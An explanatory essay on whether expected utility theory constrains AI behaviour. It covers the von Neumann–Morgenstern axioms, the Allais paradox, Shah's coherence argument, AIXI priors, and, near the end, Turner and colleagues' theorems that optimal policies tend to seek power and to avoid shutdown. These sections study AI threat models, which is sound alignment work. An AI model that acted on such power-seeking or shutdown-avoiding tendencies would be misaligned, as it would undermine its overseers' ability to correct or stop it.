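# Expected Utility Theory as a Normative Standard for Artificial Agents: The Problem of Its Generality

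## What expected utility theory says and what it is used for

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the results are uncertain. Under the theory, an agent (anything that picks among options, such as a person, a firm or software) should take the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average value the agent places on its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Economists have used the theory to explain the demand for insurance, many philosophers treat it as the standard account of practical rationality, and AI researchers have long used it to describe what a highly capable machine would be like.

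The theory is also very general, because it sets no limit on what an agent may value. If people may also describe outcomes as finely as they like, then every possible machine, including one that does nothing, counts as maximising some utility function. It is then unclear what it could mean to say that a machine ought to maximise one.

### A bet on the weather

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the theory with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Three outcomes matter to the walker: staying dry but encumbered, getting wet, and staying dry with both hands free. Which one comes about depends on the act and on the weather, which the walker does not control. The walker's credence in rain, meaning the degree of belief expressed as a probability, is 0.6. A utility function then gives each outcome a number for how strongly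 the walker prefers it: 5 for dry and encumbered, 0 for wet, 10 for dry and free. The expected utility of an act is a sum over outcomes:

EU(act) = Σ (probability of the outcome, given the act) × (utility of the outcome)

Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So the walker should take it.

If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the theory now recommends leaving it. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough. The theory also needs the relative sizes of the gaps between them, and it is not obvious where those would come from.

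### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived numerical utilities from preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We can offer this person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until the person finds it exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

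This procedure works only for someone whose preferences hang together. Four axioms state what that means, where a lottery is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. "I can't compare these" is not an available answer.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
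- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it spoils a gamble.
- Independence: mixing A and B, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern promised the proof in the first edition of their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* and printed it as an appendix to the second. Results of this type are called representation theorems.

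In outline, the proof assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as some lottery over the best and the worst, and the chance of the best in that lottery becomes the outcome's utility. Independence then allows each prize in any lottery to be replaced with its matching best-or-worst lottery, leaving a single overall chance of the best outcome. That chance equals the original lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers whichever lottery makes it larger.

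The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok gets 4, and every choice between lotteries stays the same. Preferences determine a utility function except for its scale and zero point, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different units and zero points. So there is no fact about whether Cardiff is "twice as good" as Bangkok, or whether one agent's 10 is more than another agent's 7.

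Once the outcomes are settled, the axioms rule out some combinations of choices. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in the early 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 for certain. The other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is the same except that both options pay nothing on those 66 tickets, which leaves 34 chances of $2,400 against 33 chances of $2,500. Many of the same people now choose the option that could pay $2,500. No utilities for the sums of money can produce both choices, because the first requires 0.34 × U($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × U($2,500) + 0.01 × U($0) and the second requires the reverse.

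One could still avoid the conflict with independence by saying that ending up with nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is a different and worse outcome than ending up with nothing without having had that option. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma worries that if there is no limit on which differences can make two outcomes distinct, the axioms may hardly constrain anyone's actions.

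Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both an agent's credences and its utilities from its preferences between acts whose results depend on unknown states of the world. His version, subjective expected utility, suits agents that have to judge for themselves how likely things are, as most robots and most people do.

### Maximising without calculating

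The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz stresses in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that the principle of maximising expected utility concerns which act an agent chooses and leaves open how the agent arrives at the choice. The theorem likewise does not describe an agent that calculates expected utilities before acting. One of Schwarz's exercises shows that calculating can be the wrong choice. Suppose an agent can turn left, turn right, or sit down and work out which turn is better before taking it. If sitting down takes time or effort, one of the two immediate turns will generally have a higher expected utility than sitting down. Habits and rules of thumb can therefore be good ways of maximising expected utility.

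An as-if maximiser is an agent whose choices match those of an expected utility maximiser, whatever goes on inside it. How much we learn about an agent from this description depends on what we take utilities to be, and Thoma distinguishes two views. Realists hold that utility measures something in the agent, such as the strength of its desires, so an agent can have utilities and fail to act on them. Constructivists hold that a utility function is only a convenient summary of preferences. On this view, an agent that satisfies the axioms already maximises expected utility, and one that violates them has no utility function, so the constructivist's advice is simply to have preferences that obey the axioms.

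The constructivist reading, on which preference is just choice, is appealing for artificial agents because their behaviour is usually easier to observe than anything resembling desire. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this reading, completeness holds automatically wherever the agent must choose something. Satisfying that axiom would therefore be no merit in a program that always outputs one action or another.

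### One robot, three uses

A toy example of a cleaning robot that runs for two turns helps distinguish the different uses of the theory. On each turn, the robot observes whether its battery is low or full, then either cleans a room or charges. The battery starts low. Cleaning on a low battery leaves the battery low and carries a one-in-ten risk of stranding the robot in the hallway, which ends the run. Charging fills the battery, and cleaning on a full battery carries no risk.

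The robot's policy is a rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every situation it can meet. "Always clean" is a policy, and so is "charge when low, clean when full". A history is the whole sequence of the robot's observations and actions, such as *low, charge, full, clean*. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, sets up agents in this way and lets the policy depend on the entire history so far, so the same battery reading may lead to different actions on different days. The designers also choose a reward function, which assigns numbers to states or actions, and they want the robot to maximise the long-run sum of these numbers. For example, they might assign 2 for each cleaned room, −10 for getting stranded and 0 for charging.

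Under "always clean" the robot cleans both rooms with probability 0.81 (total 4), cleans one and then gets stranded with probability 0.09 (total −8), and gets stranded at once with probability 0.1 (total −10). The expected total is 3.24 − 0.72 − 1 = 1.52. Under "charge when low, clean when full" the total is 2 for certain, and no other policy has a higher expected total.

One use of the theory is to describe behaviour. An observer who sees the robot charge first can model it as maximising expected reward and predict what it will do in a larger building. The model may predict well even if the robot contains only the line "if low, charge". Researchers also model hypothetical systems this way. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes an agent that maximises the expectation of some utility function at every point of a decision tree. It adds that this assumes nothing about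 the agent's final goals, because maximising is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

People also use the theory normatively, to judge actions. Given the reward function, a robot that cleans on a low battery has made a mistake, even though cleaning has an immediate expected reward of 0.8 and charging has none. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) draws this distinction for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it: an action can be locally good but not a fitting response, because it is not part of the optimal policy. People can make such judgments only after someone has fixed the reward function.

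Even when nobody has specified an agent's utilities, one can ask whether its choices are coherent. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) does this for language models, using expected utility as a "stated standard" and making no claim about what the model computes internally. Helzner measures how closely the agent conforms to this standard with a single number, α. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows without bound its behavior approaches always picking the option with the highest expected utility. Helzner argues that a graded measure of conformity is worth having if one adopts the standard, but does not argue that the standard is the only correct one.

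Expected utility theory is also used to design agents. Engineers can express a system's goal as a reward or utility function and look for a policy that maximises it. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) calls the Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, the most widely used model for designing agents that act under uncertainty. The reward function represents the agent's mission. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the rewards in AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, with general utility functions, partly because a user might want to specify the utility function directly. The economist Naudé (2023) discusses how the theory can help AI systems make rational decisions in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*.

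The theory can suit one of these uses and not another. Thoma notes that expected utility could be a good test of whether someone acted rationally but a bad procedure for deciding, if agents are poor at working it out and do better with simple heuristics. Similarly, knowing the reward function that designers used to train an agent does not establish which utility function, if any, describes the agent. The reward function is part of the training process, and the trained agent need not pursue it. Levine points out that an agent trained to maximise a reward often behaves in new surroundings as if it wanted something else.

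### A family of models

The cleaning robot could fail because its designers had already specified what counts as an outcome, assigned numbers to the outcomes, and decided that those numbers add up over time. Expected utility theory alone does not specify any of this.

Schwarz writes that "our model is really a family of models", whose members differ in how one fills in the details. The questions to settle include whether an agent without evidence must spread its credence evenly over the possibilities, whether some basic desires are irrational in themselves, and whether preferences must stay consistent over time. Each answer is a constraint that rules out some behaviour, and each combination of answers gives a different model. One can read each model as a description of real agents or as an ideal for them.

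Different forms of expected utility maximisation can recommend opposite choices. Suppose an open box contains $1,000, and a highly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only the closed box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that you perform the act, so it usually recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory counts only what your act brings about, so it recommends taking both.

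For practical reasons, computer scientists mostly work with restrictive versions of expected utility theory. Schwarz considers an agent whose world can be in any of 100 states at each of ten moments. There are 100¹⁰ possible sequences of states, too many to store a separate utility for each. Designers usually assume that the value of a sequence is a discounted sum of the values of its states, so they need only 100 numbers and a discount factor. This assumption saves memory, but it also excludes some agents, such as one that cares about the order in which things happen. If utilities can instead be assigned to whole histories without restriction, then for any policy a simple construction gives a utility function whose expected value that policy maximises. Whether a given machine "is an expected utility maximiser" therefore depends on which outcomes, utilities and credences are allowed.

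### The thesis in dispute

Much writing about advanced AI leaves those additions out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest statement of the resulting view, though it argues against it. On this view, rational agency can be characterised as maximising expected utility, and AI systems should be "designed and analyzed according to this normative standard". Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues find the view assumed or endorsed across the field of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values.

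The reasoning behind it, as they reconstruct it, starts from the representation theorems. Agents that break the axioms can supposedly be exploited, for example by a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Sufficiently advanced systems will therefore obey the axioms and act as if they maximised expected utility, so anyone who wants to align them should work within the theory.

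Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject both parts. They argue that a rational agent need not comply with the theory, since it may reasonably have no preference between some options. They also argue that complying is not enough to make an agent rational, since the theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. Finally, they doubt that the theory gives an analyst much information, because even an "agent" that does nothing trivially maximises some utility function.

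That last complaint affects the two halves of the thesis differently. An engineer who has written down a reward function has set a standard that a policy can fail to meet, as the robot that cleans on a low battery does. But when nobody has fixed a system's goals, an analyst who requires only that it maximise the expectation of something has not yet constrained its behaviour.

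## Why any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that we cannot test whether an agent maximises expected utility even if we know its complete policy, meaning what it would do after any history. For every policy, we can write down a utility function that the policy maximises, so every policy would pass the test.

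### The construction

Each history the agent could produce gets a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise.

Take an agent that moves twice and can go left or right each time, in a world where nothing else happens. Its policy is to go left, and then to do the opposite of whatever it has just done. There are four possible histories:

| History | Utility of the whole history | Alternative: one point per prescribed action |
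|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0 | 1 |
| left, right | 1 | 2 |
| right, left | 0 | 1 |
| right, right | 0 | 0 |

The policy produces "left, right" for certain, and no other history has as high a utility. If the agent had followed some other policy, we would have put the 1 in a different row.

The last column follows Shah's wording, in which the agent earns a point at every step where it does what its policy prescribes. If the agent mistakenly goes right first, it still earns a point for going left next, whereas the whole-history version gives 0 to both continuations.

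Counting points can go wrong when an action affects how long the run lasts. Suppose the cleaning robot starts with a low battery and runs for up to ten turns, and one charge would last for the whole run. Each turn of cleaning on a low battery carries a one-in-ten risk of stranding it, so a policy of always cleaning earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ points on average, or about 6.5. Charging on the first turn loses one point but secures the other nine. The robot therefore scores higher by charging first, even though the points were meant to reward always cleaning. The whole-history version avoids this problem because a single departure from the policy forfeits everything.

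Shah notes that the construction was not new. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) had used a version of it to make a hopeful point. Let H be the set of histories in which an AI system behaves as its user intends. If H is not empty, then some reward function has only optimal policies that stay within H. One example is the function that gives a reward if and only if the history so far belongs to H. Leike and colleagues call this example trivial. They then ask the much harder question of whether a machine could represent such a function and learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

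Assigning utilities to whole histories is a normal way to set up the theory. Levine, for example, defines the utility function on entire trajectories and then asks which policy maximises its expectation.

### Adding chance

The construction also works when the environment is unpredictable. The low-battery, two-turn robot that always cleans does what its policy prescribes whether it cleans both rooms or gets stranded along the way. All three of its possible histories therefore have a utility of 1, so its expected utility is the sum of their probabilities, 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.1 = 1.

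A robot that charges first departs from the policy immediately and gets 0. One that cleans first and then charges gets 0.1, because it matches the policy only if it gets stranded before it can charge. Always cleaning, a mistake under the designers' reward function, is the best policy under the constructed utility function.

The same reasoning covers every environment. A policy that names one action in each situation always has an expected utility of 1, and a rival policy has an expected utility equal to the probability that it never departs from the first:

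EU(rival) = P(every action the rival takes matches the policy) ≤ 1

The probabilities of rain, breakdowns or other events in the environment affect how much expected utility the alternatives have, but they can never give an alternative more than the behaviour being described.

### Policies that randomise

Some policies don't name a single action but give each action a probability, and here the construction runs into a limit.

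Suppose an agent at a junction goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. The expected utility of doing this is

0.7 × EU(left) + 0.3 × EU(right)

which is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. If going left is better, then always going left beats the mixture. The mixture is optimal only if both actions have exactly the same expected utility, and in that case always going left is optimal too, as is tossing a fair coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for ties by telling the agent to take any one of the best acts.

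We can still give the agent a utility function that assigns 1 to every history whose actions all had some chance of occurring under its policy. But that function fits an agent that splits 70–30 between two actions and one that splits 50–50 equally well. If the agent has some chance of taking every action in every situation, every history gets a 1 and the function is constant. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that, with a constant utility function, anything counts as an agent that responds optimally. Such a model avoids false predictions without making any informative ones.

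An agent can behave erratically without creating this difficulty. One of Shah's examples is an agent that follows an enormous table, filled in at random beforehand, that lists an action for every history. Its behaviour looks like noise, but the table gives only one action for each history, so the original construction fits it perfectly and no tie is necessary.

Shah's other examples are a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter "A". Neither seems to be aiming at anything, yet each maximises the expectation of some utility function. Shah was objecting to the argument that a highly intelligent machine will make coherent choices, therefore maximise expected utility, and therefore pursue goals, possibly at our expense. Since the twitching robot also maximises expected utility, maximising it does not establish that a machine has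 goals.

A reply on LessWrong, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, restates the argument as two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It accepts the argument as "technically sound" but argues that coherence and goals are connected in a way Shah missed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. Shah leaves "goal-directed" to intuition, which is a weakness if one wants a theory of goals, but the argument needs only one clear case of behaviour without a goal, and the twitching robot is fairly clear. Nobody would want to build that robot, as Shah agrees, but that is a fact about what people build and train and does not follow from the axioms.

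The construction also weakens a common worry that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. If an engineer accidentally gives a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs a toe, the result is a sore toe. A small error is catastrophic only if the function is wrong about something broad, such as whether people care about their experiences being real. Most of the functions that the construction produces don't concern anything that broad.

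### The fruit trader

The construction may seem to work only because it avoids agents whose choices are plainly inconsistent. The philosopher Adam Bales gives the example of a trader who starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The trader now has an apple again and is three pence poorer.

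If the outcomes are just "apple", "banana" and "carrot", no utility function fits the trader's choices, because they violate transitivity. The trades require U(banana) > U(apple), U(carrot) > U(banana) and U(apple) > U(carrot), and no three numbers satisfy all three inequalities.

If the outcomes are dated, the trader may value having a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3. Suppose each of these is worth 2, any other fruit at those times is worth 0, and each penny paid subtracts 1. Making all three swaps gives 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3. Refusing every swap gives 2, for the apple at time 3. Stopping after one swap gives 1, and stopping after two gives 2. The trader therefore does best by paying three pence to end up with an apple again.

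The cycle disappeared because "apple at time 1" and "apple at time 3" became different outcomes, so the trader no longer ranks the same thing in two different ways. Bales concludes more generally that an analyst who can choose the utilities freely can always assign positive utility to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Knowing that a future AI system will act as if maximising expected utility would then not help us predict what it will do.

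This freedom to redescribe outcomes also explains why the construction does not contradict the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. An agent breaks the axioms by treating the same outcome differently in different choices. If every outcome is a complete history, it includes the choice that led to it, so the same outcome can never result from a different option, and the agent cannot treat it inconsistently.

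### Choosing the beliefs instead

Expected utility depends on credences as well as utilities, and credences can be adjusted in a similar way to fit behaviour. In the umbrella example, with utilities of 5, 0 and 10, leaving the umbrella at home was a mistake because the walker's credence in rain was 0.6. It would have been the right choice at any credence below 0.5. Someone who knew the walker's utilities but not their credences therefore could not call either act irrational.

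Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a far more general result about AIXI. AIXI is an idealised agent that assigns a starting credence to every environment a computer could simulate, updates these credences as observations come in, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. The rewards come from the environment and lie between 0 and 1, so an analyst cannot adjust them to suit the agent. The starting credences, or prior, usually favour environments that a short program can describe. A program's length depends on the programming language, here a universal Turing machine, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

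A construction by Leike and Hutter shows how much depends on the prior. It starts with any policy that a computer could carry out, such as doing nothing, and an environment that behaves as an ordinary prior would predict for as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the reward is 0 forever, which they call going to hell. A new prior, which they call the dogmatic prior, gives this environment most of the weight and spreads the rest over everything else.

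In Leike and Hutter's formula, the parameter ε sets the strength of the dogma. With ε = 0.1, AIXI's credence in the hell environment is 10/11. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, because it earns reward only if the threat is unreal, and that reward is at most 1. Obeying is worth the policy's expected value under the ordinary prior. If that value is more than 0.1, obeying is the only optimal action.

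Experience cannot correct the belief, because while AIXI obeys, the hell environment produces exactly the observations that the ordinary prior predicts. AIXI's credence in that environment therefore stays at 10/11, and AIXI never tests the belief by disobeying. In a task that rewards correct guesses about a sequence of bits, such a prior can lock AIXI into a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

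The one exception is that AIXI may stop obeying if it comes to expect less than ε from doing so, since it then has little to lose. This exception disappears if the agent has a finite lifetime, because for any policy, some prior makes that policy's actions the only optimal ones for as long as the agent lives. Another prior, the indifference prior, makes all policies optimal at once. An agent with this prior in effect believes that a random hidden key scrambles each action before it takes effect, so it expects no action to do better than any other. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from taking any action.

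These priors are bizarre, and Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind them should count as unnatural. Saying what makes a machine natural is harder. One could require that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and some reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine. Giving the agent an extra reason to explore helps more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its credence, and acts as if it were true. However, this adds something to expected utility theory. An agent that maximises expected reward under a dogmatic prior has no reason to explore, and it makes no mistake by the theory's standard.

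### What the axioms exclude

With so much freedom on both sides, it is easy to forget that the axioms can be violated. What they need is a fixed list of outcomes. Varian, in *The Allais paradox*, presents the Allais choices with larger sums than the hundred-ticket lottery:

| Gamble | Wins 5 million | Wins 1 million | Wins nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | never | 100% | never |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
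| C | never | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | never | 90% |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Let the outcomes be the amounts of money and nothing else, and write U(0), U(1) and U(5) for their utilities. Preferring A to B means that

U(1) > 0.10 U(5) + 0.89 U(1) + 0.01 U(0)

Subtract 0.89 U(1) from both sides:

0.11 U(1) > 0.10 U(5) + 0.01 U(0)

Then add 0.89 U(0) to both sides:

0.11 U(1) + 0.89 U(0) > 0.10 U(5) + 0.90 U(0)

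The left side is the expected utility of C, and the right side is that of D. Anyone who prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D, whatever the three utilities are and however greedy or cautious the person is.

Redescribing the outcomes removes the contradiction, as it did for the fruit trader. Let U(0) = 0, U(1) = 10 and U(5) = 15, and suppose that getting nothing after turning down a sure million is a separate outcome with a utility of −100. Then A has an expected utility of 10 and B has 1.5 + 8.9 − 1 = 9.4, while C has 1.1 and D has 1.5. The usual preferences, A over B and D over C, now both maximise expected utility.

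Changing the credences can also make the choices consistent with expected utility theory. Keep the original three outcomes, but suppose the person distrusts gamble B and believes that it has a 10 percent chance of paying nothing and only an 80 percent chance of paying 1 million. B is then worth 1.5 + 8 = 9.5, which is again less than A. So the derivation holds only for people who accept the stated odds. It also assumes that they prefer what they choose. Someone who was indifferent to money could pick A and D on a whim without violating the theory. To rule this out, an observer would need further evidence, such as the person's willingness to pay a little to keep A.

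*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) reports a theorem by Grabiszewski about this kind of redescription, which covers finite decision problems in Savage's framework. If the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and monotone (roughly, improving an act's results never makes the act worse), one can embed the problem in a larger one, with different states and outcomes, in which the same preferences maximise expected utility. Blume and colleagues infer that expected utility theory's empirical content comes from what the states and outcomes mean. They also worry that experiments on rationality may test only "agreement with the experimenter's view of the world".

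Agreeing on the outcomes does not settle whether people who choose A and D are making a mistake. According to *The Allais Paradox* (Mongin, 2018), Allais was concerned with "the rational man" and not "the real man", and offered the example as a normative argument. The derivation shows that the choices are incompatible with the axioms, but not which of the two should be rejected.

### When the theory is empty

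The Allais derivation relies on lotteries. Shah points out that in a deterministic world, where each action leads to one known result, most of the axioms have nothing to apply to. The axioms then require only that the agent's preferences over outcomes be transitive. If the outcomes are whole histories, any behaviour meets this requirement, because we can rank the history the agent chose above the ones it did not.

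Shah has also suggested thinking of the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. With ten outcomes, there are 45 pairs to choose between, but if an agent's preferences are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes determines all 45 choices. Lotteries over the outcomes make the number of options infinite, yet ten numbers are still enough to describe the agent's choices if it satisfies the axioms. This compact description is possible because the axioms restrict the agent's behaviour. But the theorem does not constrain what the ten numbers are, so an agent that values human life above everything else and an agent that places no value on it can both satisfy the axioms.

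How much the theory excludes therefore depends on what the analyst has fixed beforehand. It excludes nothing if outcomes can be whole histories and their utilities can be anything. Any policy that specifies one action in each situation then maximises expected utility for some utility function, and a policy that randomises does so for a function that gives equal expected utility to the actions it mixes. Even if the analyst fixes the rewards but leaves the prior free, almost any policy is optimal under some prior.

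Expected utility theory rules out some behaviour when the same outcomes occur in several choices, the agent's credences cannot be adjusted to fit each choice, and the agent is not indifferent between the outcomes. The same utility function must then fit all the choices. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* sets up the theory this way, requiring one utility function over a fixed set of outcomes to fit the agent's behaviour in every possible decision tree. No such function fits an agent that pays to get an apple instead of a banana in one tree and pays to get a banana instead of an apple in another, if outcomes consist only of the fruit and the money.

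A forum post, *a simple toy coherence theorem*, gets a non-trivial result by setting every reward before the final state to zero. It calls this assumption "load-bearing", because any policy would again be optimal under some choice of earlier rewards. Shah agrees that the theory becomes more interesting when outcomes are states of the world at a single moment. But such utilities cannot capture everything people care about, such as whether somebody kept a promise along the way, and the axioms give no reason to expect an AI system to have utilities of this kind.

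## Constraints that give the theory content, and how to measure what they rule out

Expected utility theory gains some content if we assume that an agent cares only about the state of the world at each moment. This assumption rules out some behaviour even in a world with two states, though how much it rules out depends on the environment.

### Stay or switch

There are two states, A and B. At every step the agent either stays or switches to the other state. A deterministic policy based on the current state assigns one action to A and one to B, so there are four such policies.

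Suppose the agent gets a reward for each state it visits and discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. If A gives a higher reward than B, an agent in A should stay, and an agent in B should switch, because that brings it to A soonest. If B gives the higher reward, the agent should do the reverse. The other two policies, always staying and always switching, are never optimal when the rewards differ.

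| Policy | Rewards on states that make it optimal | Rewards on actions that make it optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A and remain there | A pays more | 1 for staying in A or switching in B |
| Go to B and remain there | B pays more | 1 for switching in A or staying in B |
| Always stay | only equal rewards | 1 for staying |
| Always switch | only equal rewards | 1 for switching |

Let the reward per step be 1 in state A and 0 in state B, with γ = 0.9. An agent that goes to A and stays there collects a discounted total of 10 if it starts in A and 9 if it starts in B. An agent that always switches collects about 5.3 and 4.7. An agent that never moves collects 10 and 0, so an observer who only sees it in A can't detect its mistake of staying in B.

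The restriction excludes more policies as the number of states grows. With ten states, and an action leading from each state to every state, there are 10¹⁰ deterministic policies. If the state rewards all differ, only ten of these policies can be optimal, one for each state that might have the highest reward.

It is also easy to lose. If the reward can depend on the previous state as well as the current one, we can give the agent a reward of 1 whenever the two differ, and always switching is optimal again. In this world we can infer the actions from the sequence of states, so utilities over sequences of states are as permissive as utilities over actions. We ruled out two policies only by assuming that a visit to A is worth the same whatever came before it.

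### Restricting what the agent may value

Because nobody can list the states of the environment in many cases, some alignment researchers work with "instrumental" reward functions, which treat two histories alike if the environment would then respond in the same way to anything the agent might do next. Suppose the cleaning robot waves its arm before it starts work. If the wave leaves the room, the battery and everything else as they would have been, an instrumental reward function cannot reward the wave for its own sake. If the wave drains the battery and a full battery is worth having, waving is a mistake.

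If waving doesn't reduce the robot's reward, though, the restriction permits it to wave or not. A camera that records the robot's movements would weaken the restriction further, since each wave would then change the environment, and the reward could depend on that change.

Economists more often restrict how utility varies with a resource. The Allais choices conflict with expected utility theory only because the same sums of money appear in both. If the second choice had involved 2 million and 6 million instead of 1 million and 5 million, every pattern of answers would have fitted some utility function, because the theory alone lets us assign any utility to each sum. If we assume that utility rises with money, we exclude an agent that turns down a free dollar. If we also assume that each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, we exclude an agent that prefers an even chance of $100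 or nothing to a sure $50.

These two assumptions have stronger consequences than they may seem to. The economist Matthew Rabin made this point in 2000, and a rough version of the argument needs only a geometric series. Take an agent that, however rich or poor it is, refuses an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10. A dollar at $11 above its present wealth can then be worth at most 10/11 as much to it as a dollar at $10 below. This happens again with every further $21, so the value of larger and larger prizes levels off. Measured in dollars at the agent's present wealth, no prize is worth more than

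21 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 231

Each additional dollar lost lowers the agent's utility by more than the last, and by the same reasoning a loss of $168 lowers it by at least 240 of the same units. The agent must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $168 or winning $1 billion. Most people would take that bet, so if they also refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, their utilities don't have this form.

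For AI systems, the matching assumption would be that utility rises with money or computing power. That gives predictions, but one of them, that the system will take more of the resource when it is free, just restates the assumption.

A third approach is to require that the utility function be simple. A robot that faces 20 situations with two possible actions in each has 2²⁰ deterministic policies, about a million. There are at most 2,047 descriptions of ten bits or fewer, so if each describes a utility function with a single best policy, at most one policy in 512 is best for any of them. An agent that follows a huge table of random actions will almost certainly fail the requirement, because a utility function built to fit it has to contain the table. The requirement reflects the idea that describing a system by its goals is useful only if the description is shorter than a list of what the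 system does.

However, a simplicity constraint does not exclude Shah's twitching robot, because "Twitching is good" is a very short description. A description's length also depends on the language we choose, as with the priors of AIXI.

### Drawing the goals at random

An analyst who doesn't know a system's utility function can still put a probability distribution over the functions it might have. This gives statistical predictions, which depend heavily on what the utility functions are defined over.

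Suppose an agent first chooses whether to switch itself off or stay on, then presses a button twice, choosing red or green each time. If it stayed on, a screen shows the colour of each button it presses; otherwise the screen stays blank. We draw a utility for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution, so every outcome is equally likely to be the best.

| Utilities attach to | Outcomes after switching off | Outcomes after staying on | Chance that switching off is best |
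|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of actions | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Sequences of screens | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |
| The final screen | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |

If the agent can care about actions for their own sake, we can predict its first move no better than by tossing a coin. If it cares only about what it sees, most randomly drawn utility functions favour staying on, because the agent can see more things that way than if it shuts down.

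Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of reasoning into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using Markov decision processes with rewards attached to states. They aimed to assess instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, such as resources or their own survival.

They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability, starting there, to get whatever it might want:

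POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of V*(s, γ) − R(s)

Here V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can achieve from state s. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for starting in s, and the factor in front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the mean of one draw. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to a second state has a power of 2/3, the mean of the larger of two draws.

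A different distribution could reverse the order. For example, if we are certain that only the shutdown state carries a reward, that state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore counted permutations to get a claim that does not depend on a particular distribution.

Suppose an agent that maximises its long-run average reward can either shut down or enter a room with two states, in either of which it can remain forever. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to shutdown and the two room states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of these, so entering the room is better in the other four. The general proof pairs each arrangement in which shutdown has the highest reward with one in which that reward is swapped with a reward in the room. Entering the room is better in the swapped arrangement, and no two arrangements lead to the same swapped one, so at least as many arrangements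 favour the room as favour shutdown.

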